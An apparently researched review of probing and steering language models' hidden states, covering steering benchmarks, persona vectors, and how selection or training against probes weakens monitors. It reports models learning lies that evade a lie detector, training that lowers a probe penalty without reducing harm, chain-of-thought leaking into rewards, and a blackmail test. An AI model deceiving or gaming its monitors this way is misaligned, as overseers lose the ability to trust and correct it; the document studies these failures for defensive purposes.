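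Interventions can also do harm. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 tasks, and a monitor flags 8 of the 10 failing runs and 9 of the 90 successful ones. If interrupting the flagged runs rescues 2 of the 8 and spoils 3 of the 9, the agent ends up with 89 successes. This may be how the critic mentioned in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* could lower an agent's success rate despite its AUROC of 0.94. An operator has to measure how often the intervention rescues and spoils runs, because neither rate can be inferred from the monitor's accuracy.

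Length forecasts carry less risk, since a mistake only wastes time. Suppose a server handles two requests at once and starts the next pair when both are finished. The next four requests will produce responses of 50, 800, 60 and 700 tokens. If the server pairs them in order of arrival, the pairs take 800 and 700 steps, or 1,500 in total. If it uses length forecasts to pair the two short responses and the two long ones, the pairs take 60 and 800 steps, or 860 in total. Servers that replace each request as soon as it finishes already waste less time, so they gain less from pairing.

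A server can also use the forecasts to answer short requests first. If it handles one request at a time, and responses of 800, 100 and 50 tokens arrive in that order, they finish after 883 steps on average. In the reverse order, the average is 383. However, the longest request then finishes after 950 steps instead of 800, and on a busy server it could wait much longer.

This kind of scheduling depends more on ranking responses correctly by length than on predicting their exact lengths, so Spearman's correlation is a relevant measure. For the chat models that Dong and colleagues tested, the correlation was at least 0.80 on familiar prompts but much lower on new ones. How much time such forecasts save also depends on the traffic and the server.

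### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The usual way to edit a hidden state is to add a steering vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which studies how to make models less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), writes this as

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction with a length of 1, and α sets how far to move along it. If v points towards sycophancy, a negative α reduces sycophancy. Researchers have several ways to find v:

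- *Difference of means*: subtract the average hidden state for texts without the attribute from the average for texts with it.
- *Probe weights*: train a linear probe to detect the attribute and use its weights w as the direction.
- *Direct training*: adjust v until adding it makes the model assign a high probability to example texts that have the attribute.

The probe's weights seem a natural choice of steering direction because moving the hidden state along them changes the probe's score faster than moving it in any other direction. Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = 0. For the hidden state (0.5, −1), the probe computes z = 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and estimates a probability of 0.08. With α = 0.2, the edit adds 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), which gives the state (1.1, −0.2). The score z rises by 0.2 × (3² + 4²) = 5 to 2.5, and the estimate becomes 0.92.

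But if the later layers choose the next word by computing four times the first number minus three times the second, the result is 5 both before the edit (2 + 3) and after it (4.4 + 0.6). The edit then moves the probe's estimate from very low to very high without changing the word the model writes.

Probe weights can be a poor steering direction even if the model uses the property the probe detects. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the sum of a property value and a topic value, and the second is the topic value alone. A probe can isolate the property by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to the hidden state raises the property value by 2 but lowers the topic value by 1, so the response may drift off its subject. If hidden states with and without the property have the same average topic value, and their average property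 values differ by 1, the difference of means is (1, 0), and adding it changes only the property.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared detection with steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, each method had to recognise a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a finished text. For steering, the models answered general instructions while the researchers pushed them to bring in the concept. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

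O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a good answer that never mentions the bridge scores zero, as does fluent text about the bridge that ignores the instruction. The table gives averages over both models and two layers in each.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
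| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts about equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Both scored far below prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to mention the concept. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks hidden states into features without labelled examples. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept raised the AUROC considerably but didn't improve steering.

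The training texts could partly explain why the linear probe steers badly. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the Gemma models wrote those without it, from different instructions. A probe might therefore learn to tell which model wrote a text, which doesn't help with steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by having one model write both versions of each response to the same instruction. The linear probe still did badly. In tests on text concepts with the smaller Gemma model, it wasn't among the methods that improved the overall score by at least 0.1.

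The low score for features is less reliable. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised method and scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This suggests that the original comparison often used the wrong feature for a concept. Even so, LoRA scored well below prompting.

These experiments show that a high AUROC is a poor reason to expect a probe's weights to steer well. They concern concepts in finished texts, so they don't measure how well a planning probe's weights would steer.

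### Persona vectors

A single direction can sometimes be used for both reading and steering. The best-known examples are the *persona vectors* that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found these vectors by separately prompting a model to show a trait and to suppress it, then comparing the hidden states. The traits were "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making things up).

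According to *Where is the Mind?*, these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding the vector for such a trait induced the misbehaviour, and subtracting the vector suppressed it. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the same vector both predicted changes in the trait and changed the model's behaviour when added or subtracted.

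A monitor could forecast a trait in a single response by computing v·h at the end of the prompt. This forecast needs the same checks as any other probe, because it might only detect an instruction to flatter the user.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector represents the trait it changes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares a vector made for sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles, each calculated as the difference between the model playing a role and the model as its default assistant. It reports that the role vectors reduce sycophancy about as well as the targeted one. If a model is sycophantic by default, moving it away from that default may be enough to reduce the sycophancy. This might not matter to an operator who only wants less sycophancy, but a role vector may cause other changes too.

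Steering with a vector for one trait can also affect others. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests the effects of adding a persona vector while fine-tuning a model on data that show the trait. At each steering strength, it measures the trait, coherence, general knowledge, how often attacks on the model succeed and how often the model complies with unsafe requests. Anyone who steers a deployed model would need a similar set of tests, since a test for sycophancy alone would miss a rise in unsafe answers.

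The right layer also varies by model and attribute. The audit steers Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, but Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 for both. For a larger Qwen model that earlier work hadn't covered, it uses the layers at the same relative depth. This is a reasonable guess, but the best relative depth may not be the same in a larger model.

### Steering one token or every token

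*Where is the Mind?* suggests that persona vectors act as gateways to a broad range of behaviour that the model has already learned. If so, steering should fail if it starts after the model has committed to a particular course. Most steering methods don't test this, because they apply the edit at every token the model writes.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, studied a shorter edit they call *prefix steering*. It steers only the last token of the prompt, where planning probes are usually applied, or that token and the next few. Across four models and five tasks, steering a single token often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, while doing less damage to the model's general abilities. The balance between control and damage was competitive with prompting, and better in some settings.

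Their explanation is that editing one token can have much the same effect as adding an instruction to the prompt. Each attention head outputs a weighted average over the tokens it attends to,

o = Σ a_j·c_j / Σ a_j

where a_j is the weight on token j and c_j is the content that token supplies. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights of 3 and 1, and their contents are 2 and 6. Its output is (6 + 6) / 4 = 3. An added instruction with a weight of 4 and a content of 5 changes the output to (6 + 6 + 20) / 8 = 4. Editing the second token can have the same effect if it changes that token's weight to 5 and its content to 5.2, since (6 + 26) / 8 is also 4. The edited token then does the work of the original token and the instruction together.

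The weights depend on which later token is attending, so an edit that matches the instruction for one token may not match it for the next. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the states where the match is exact. In their experiments, matching generally became less accurate with longer instructions or more edited tokens. The proof covers attention at a single layer and holds the other hidden states fixed, so it doesn't show that the whole model would respond the same way to the edit and the instruction.

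Prefix steering may change the model's plan, but it could also work through the text. If the edit makes the model open with an enthusiastic sentence, the model may stay enthusiastic because it continues from that sentence. Researchers could check this by forcing the same opening with and without the edit. If the attribute then appeared more often with the edit, the difference would have to come from the edited hidden state. One of Zhu and Zhu's results suggests that the hidden state does have such an effect. Prefix steering still worked when the task was to format a final answer after a stretch of reasoning, although the reasoning might have mentioned the format.

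A brief edit works only in the right place, which for couplets was usually the last word of the first line, not the line break. Maar and colleagues tried every layer and several positions for each model and pair of attributes, and kept the layer and position with the strongest effect. They also found that the attention heads carrying rhyme information contribute little to answering questions. An operator would probably have to repeat the search for each new attribute.

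In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt strongly changes the hidden states of some tokens and barely affects others. They trained steering models to imitate this pattern by setting the steering strength for each token based on its hidden state. These models did better than existing ways of editing hidden states, and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona steering. But the method learns from the effects of a prompt, so it is most useful to someone who already has a prompt that works and wants to adjust its strength.

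### Side effects and unfamiliar prompts

Yang and colleagues tested this claim more broadly. They compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, measuring how well each expressed the concept and how much it damaged language, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. They averaged eleven kinds of damage into one score. A version of the imitation method that edits every layer raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, more than prompting did. Its average damage was 0.12, measured as a share of each scale's range. Every method that edits hidden states and expressed concepts better than prompting also did more damage than prompting.

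An operator who wants a concept to be very prominent might still prefer steering to prompting and accept the damage. Yang and colleagues tested each prompt at only one strength, while they tried up to 14 strengths for most of the steering methods. A more insistent prompt might express the concept more strongly and also do more damage.

Some of the damage may be unavoidable in this kind of test. If someone asks for a recipe and the model has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, saying more about the bridge will usually make the response less relevant to the recipe. The trade-off could be milder for attributes that suit the request, such as a warmer tone.

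Yang and colleagues trained the steering methods on English, then gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish to see whether the effects carry over to unfamiliar prompts. The table shows results for the smaller model on 50 text concepts. Gains and losses are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, and the last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained in the other languages.

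| Method | Concept gain, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Imitation of prompts, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Vectors generated by a second network (HyperSteer) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

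For most methods, the concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the responses followed the instruction less closely. An operator who checked only for the concept would miss this.

At low strengths, steering sometimes improved abilities unrelated to the target concept, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the directions overlap with those for other concepts. If they are right, the side effects come from the direction as well as the size of the edit, and lowering the strength won't remove them entirely.

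### Which attributes respond

The difference of means did poorly on AxBench, but it works well for some attributes. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested personality, sentiment and language attributes at three levels of detail. The broadest level names an attribute, such as enthusiasm. The next specifies how to express it, for example with celebratory emphasis, and the most detailed requires an exact word, such as "hooray". The table shows scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three kinds of attribute. Each score combines expression of the attribute, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 4.

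| Method | Broad attribute | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

These averages come from the scores Xu and colleagues report for each kind of attribute. Their text gives slightly lower averages, such as 2.76 and 0.07 for the difference of means, but the pattern is the same. Steering can match a simple prompt on broad attributes. On exact wording, the difference of means does no better than no steering, and even the trained vector does much worse than prompting.

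The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar decline. But on those models, prompts with three examples beat the steering methods even for broad attributes, although the steering vectors had 70 training examples per attribute.

Xu and colleagues point out that the level of detail helps explain the disagreement with AxBench. Many of AxBench's concepts are narrow, and its instructions weren't chosen to suit them. The questions in the newer benchmark belong to the same domain as the attribute, and the models often expressed the broad attributes without steering.

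Steering toward exact wording may be difficult because the model has to write a particular word once, in a suitable place, while a fixed vector pushes on every token in the same way. Increasing the vector's strength made the responses worse, and they still often lacked the required wording. Lindsey and colleagues had more success when they injected a feature for "green" at the line break of a poem, but they had a feature for that word and knew where the model would use it. Steering toward a specific word can therefore work, but it takes much more knowledge of the model than changing the tone does.

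Response length would be worth testing, because chat models estimate it poorly and asking for an exact number of tokens may not work. Steering along a length direction might change when the model stops, or it might change only the probe's estimate, as in the example with w = (3, 4).

### When a forecast improves on asking

If an operator can describe an attribute and wants it in every response, asking the model for it is usually better than steering the model's hidden states. Asking works for exact wording as well as tone, tends to do less damage, and requires no access to hidden states. Predicting what the model will write adds little in this case, because the operator would make the same request whatever the prediction.

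A forecast is more valuable when only some responses need to change. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 responses would be harmful, and a steering vector that prevents the harm also spoils 5% of the acceptable responses it is applied to. Steering all 1,000 responses would spoil about 50 acceptable ones. If the operator steers only the responses flagged by a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate, the vector is applied to about 50 acceptable responses and spoils two or three of them. However, any harmful responses the monitor misses would still get through.

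But the operator could use the same monitor to decide when to add an instruction to the prompt. The benefit comes from using the forecast to avoid unnecessary corrections, and it would be similar for any correction with side effects. Editing hidden states is justified only if it does something that an instruction cannot.

One such case is a belief that the model may not give up when asked. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Telling the model that the test was real might not have had this effect, because the model could have doubted it. Editing might also help when users try to talk a model out of its instructions, since a change to hidden states gives them no instruction to argue against. Wu and colleagues mention such attacks as a weakness of prompting, but their benchmark doesn't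 test whether steering resists them better.

None of these steering benchmarks uses a forecast to decide which responses to change. To find out whether latent plans improve control, researchers could take the responses that a planning probe flags and randomly assign each to a new draft, an added instruction or an edit to the hidden state. They would compare how many bad responses each method prevented and how many acceptable ones it spoiled. The trial should also include a classifier that flags responses using only the prompt's text, since it might choose the same cases without using hidden states.

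## How training and selection can spoil the signal

An operator who regenerates or corrects every response that a planning probe flags will mostly send users low-scoring responses. This helps as long as the score tracks the behaviour the operator cares about, such as lying. But some bad responses also score low, and anything that pushes scores down favours them along with the good ones. The correlation between score and behaviour then weakens, which researchers describe as the model gaming the monitor. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

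The model doesn't need to intend any of this. Throwing away high-scoring drafts leaves the model unchanged, while training makes many small adjustments to its weights that lower the score. An adjustment that alters the hidden state without improving the response can lower the score just as well as one that improves it.

### Watching, choosing and training

How much the correlation weakens depends on how people use the scores. Watching weakens it least, because the probe only raises alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's activation classifiers check every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This counts as watching as long as the alarms don't influence training or the choice of outputs.

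Selecting drafts by their probe scores can make the scores less reliable than monitoring alone does. The operator generates several drafts and keeps those with low scores, so the bad drafts that the probe misses get through. Training the model on the score can reduce its reliability the most, because the model may start to produce responses and hidden states unlike any in the data used to fit the probe.

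Monitoring can gradually turn into selection. A developer who compares four versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms has selected on the monitor's score, although choosing among only four applies little selection pressure. The pressure adds up if the developer repeats this after every change to the training data. Outsiders can apply pressure too, since people who want harmful responses can find ways to evade monitors that read hidden states.

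### Selecting drafts by score

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are bad. A probe flags 90 of the bad drafts and 45 of the good ones. The operator discards the flagged drafts, leaving 865, of which 10 are bad. The share of bad drafts falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

If the operator runs the same probe on the remaining drafts with the same threshold, it flags none of them. Its recall was 90% on the original drafts and is now zero. Selection removed most of the bad drafts, but the probe misses the rest, so an operator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that none were left.

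Someone has to check the drafts in another way. A reviewer who read a random 300 of the 865 would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one bad draft. A second probe that catches 90% of bad drafts, regardless of how the first probe scored them, would find about nine of the ten bad drafts, but it may find none if both probes rely on the same clues.

Keeping only the lowest-scoring of many drafts applies more selection pressure than rejecting drafts that score above a threshold. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is bad but scores lower than any good draft. An operator who keeps the lowest-scoring of 10 drafts will pick a draft like this about 1% of the time. With 1,000 drafts, this rises to 63%. Generating more drafts helps at first, because the operator can avoid the bad ones that the probe recognises, but eventually it makes the result worse.

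Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) saw no such reversal with up to 256 drafts in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to score Gemma-3-12B's attempts to correct or retract its own false claims. The success rate kept rising with the number of drafts, and at 256 it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded the drafts itself. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and judged success, using much the same method. If the probes had learned some of Gemini's mistakes, the test would count those as successes. The researchers did also audit the labels by hand.

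A planning probe can choose among drafts only after each is a few tokens long, because all the drafts start from the same hidden state.

### Rewarding lies that go undetected

Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI system whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer hides that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

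The researchers assumed that reviewers like a lie if they don't notice it. They therefore simulated reviewers who gave a truthful answer a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

Lying indiscriminately earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. If it catches 57%, indiscriminate lying earns 0.29 on average, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Yet after reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the model's answers were lies. The model had learned to produce the kinds of lie that the detector misses. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of answers were lies.

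The training method also mattered. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own answers, so it can hit on lies that earn a high reward. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) instead uses fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With DPO and realistic detectors, fewer than 25% of answers were lies. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model also reduced undetected lies. In reinforcement learning with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, and almost none were when it was strong.

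The detector still had some use after training went wrong. Many lies from the model with 93% scored below the original threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms.

This test is demanding because the reviewers preferred lies that passed the detector. But a developer who trains on user ratings may face the same problem if users prefer reassuring answers to true ones.

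### Which model's hidden states the probe reads

Prasad and colleagues also trained Gemma on their probes' scores, without rewarding false claims that went unnoticed. Probes identified suspect claims in the model's long answers, and the model had to maintain, retract or correct each one. Separate probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

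The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 points of the reduction. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13 points, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Adding the same monitor to the untrained model and inserting the monitor's corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

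The 10 points are the clearest evidence that training improved behaviour, because they don't depend on the monitor. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. The method was also cheap, at about $3,800 for the rewards in the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check the facts with web search.

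*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a failure with fixed probes. The researchers took two models that readily answer harmful requests, one of them a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. For each token of a response, they added a penalty of

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and positive values mean "harmful". A token with a score of 2 has a penalty of 3, and the penalty disappears at −1. During training the penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the responses stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

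Both studies kept the probe's weights fixed, but the probes read different models. Prasad and colleagues ran each response through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the probe to that copy, so training could raise the reward only by changing what the model wrote. In the harmfulness experiments, the probe read the model being trained, and the training procedure calculated which changes to that model's hidden states would lower the penalty. Training could therefore lower the penalty without making the text much less harmful.

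In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both approaches on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used a probe to rank the original model's responses, then used DPO to favour the lowest-scoring ones. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. In the other, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added a penalty from a probe on its hidden states, which changed during training. The model gave toxic responses 35% of the time, compared with 38% without the penalty. The second task is harder because the training text is toxic. Each figure also comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the three-response difference in the second experiment could be chance.

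Reading a frozen copy doesn't fully prevent gaming. Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original model's hidden states, and the trained models evaded it through how they worded their answers. A frozen copy seems to work best when nothing else in training rewards the bad behaviour.

The probes in these studies read responses, whereas the earliest forecast a planning probe can make comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A frozen copy of the model wouldn't work as a source of reward for that kind of probe, because it would have processed only the prompt and would give the same score whatever the trained model wrote next. A developer who wanted to train on such a forecast would have to read it from the model being trained, and the fixed harmfulness probe failed in that setup.

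### Refitting the probe during training

When the researchers refitted the probe after every update to the model in the harmfulness experiments, harmfulness fell well below the level with a fixed probe, and the models kept most of their general abilities. A similar experiment made Qwen3-14B more honest on prompts that pressured it to contradict its own beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with several at once.

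The less harmful responses weren't always good. At the chosen stages of training, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were disrupted text, particularly those from the second model, Mistral 7B. The probe penalises harmful content but doesn't indicate what the model should write instead. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, responses stayed coherent and relevant.

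Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, defends this kind of research but worries more about refitted probes than fixed ones. If a model learns to satisfy a fixed probe, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards. Repeatedly refitting the probe during training pushes the model to become hard to probe at all. That would make such tools less useful for auditing a model with evidence that played no part in its training, which some researchers see as their main use. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* also supports the research but warns against the straightforward version for language models.

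So far, the experiments don't show the damage that Nanda fears. Probes trained from scratch on the retrained models detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models.

However, these figures come from labelled examples like those used to fit the probes, not from the retrained models' own responses. They show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but a probe that detects this difference could still miss harmful responses that a model continues to write, like the ten bad drafts that survived selection. Experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters also can't rule out Nanda's claim that repeated refitting will *eventually* make a model hard to probe, since this could still happen with larger models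 or longer training.

### Checks outside the training loop

A developer can train on some probes and keep others for testing. In Wehner and Fritz's DPO experiment, the probe used for training had an AUROC of 0.977 afterwards and the held-out probes had 0.938, so training on one probe didn't make the others useless.

But keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they stay accurate. When Wehner and Fritz trained the model with a classifier that read only the text, the held-out probes scored 0.866 and newly trained ones only 0.770. This may be because training removed the most obvious toxic responses and left those that are harder to recognise. The results are also noisy, since they come from a single run with two probes of each kind.

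Checking behaviour independently of the detector is a stronger safeguard. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, one model lied in 93% of its answers and another in 8%, but both would have looked mostly honest to a developer who used the detector at its training threshold. Cundy and Gleave could tell them apart because they used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the facts in the prompt, and its judgements agreed with human ones 91% of the time.

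An independent check can become less reliable when researchers also use it to choose a model. The honesty scores for Qwen3-14B seem to come from the same 100 prompts that the researchers used to pick the best stage of training. If so, the scores are probably slightly too high. For harmfulness, the researchers also tested the chosen models on a separate set of prompts, which avoids this problem.

Planning probes have an advantage here because many of their forecasts can be checked against the finished response. For example, a probe is wrong if it predicts 800 tokens and the model writes 200. An operator could let a small random sample of responses finish without intervening, including some that the probe flagged, and track how often the forecasts were right. For dangerous content, a reviewer could read the sample before any user saw it. Forecasts are much harder to check when they concern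 properties that a finished response may not reveal, such as whether the model was lying.

Retraining a probe after each model update is useful even if the model was not trained on the probe's score, because the update may have changed how hidden states encode the property. But a probe retrained only on old examples may miss new kinds of failure, so the developer also needs new labels for the updated model's own responses.

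### Keeping visible reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI applies a similar principle to the chain of thought. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, it recommended hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This might help because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, if no reward depends on the reasoning, it may contain information that training discourages the model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. The paper makes the same point about hidden states.

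This protects the monitor from direct pressure, much like a held-out probe. But rewarding the answer can change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Monitors still need testing after training, especially since written reasoning may become less informative for other reasons.

Developers have also found the rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its recent models, but its own analysis found no clear damage to monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in an outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading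 CoT during RL"*. These accidents suggest that limited exposure may do little harm, but they are weak evidence about deliberate and sustained training on the reasoning.

The same accident is less likely with hidden states. A grader that reads text can easily be given the reasoning by mistake, but a probe affects the reward only if someone builds a connection between them. Nanda expects this to be a lot of work in leading developers' training systems, although a commenter on his post thought it would take a few days at most.

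### Training models to be easier to monitor

A developer could use training to make monitors work better instead of protecting them from it. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour. It finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The paper calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It also finds that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

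These findings concern measuring monitorability and choosing models for it. To train for it directly, a developer could add the probe's prediction error to the training objective:

loss = task loss + λ × probe error

Here λ sets how much the probe's accuracy matters. Penalising the probe's error has a different effect from penalising a high score. Suppose the probe gives a bad response only a 0.05 probability of being bad. A penalty on the score would be 0.05, so training would favour this kind of mistake, whereas a penalty on the error would be −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, and would discourage it.

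To calculate the error, the developer has to know which responses are bad. Training could therefore make known failures easier to detect without doing the same for unknown ones. It might also add a signal to the hidden state that the probe can read but the model doesn't use, like the rhyme decodable at the line break in Qwen3-32B. A monitor could still rely on such a signal, but later training might change the behaviour without changing the signal.

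Sampling also limits planning probes, because training on the hidden state can't reveal a choice that hasn't happened yet. Training the model to commit earlier could make the outcome more predictable, but it might also make responses less varied or prevent the model from correcting a poor start.

Wehner and Fritz provide some indirect evidence that training can preserve readability. Newly trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.926 after DPO with a single probe and 0.992 after DPO with ten, compared with 0.770 after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probes detect. But in both cases the model learned only from pairs of texts and never received the scores, so it isn't clear why this would happen. More training runs would show whether the difference is real.

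Training for monitorability looks most promising for failures such as loops, broken formats and wrong answers to maths problems. Developers can label these easily, and ordinary training seldom rewards a model for hiding them. Deception is harder because reviewers would label the lies they miss as honest answers, and training on those labels would teach the model to make such lies look honest to the probe too.
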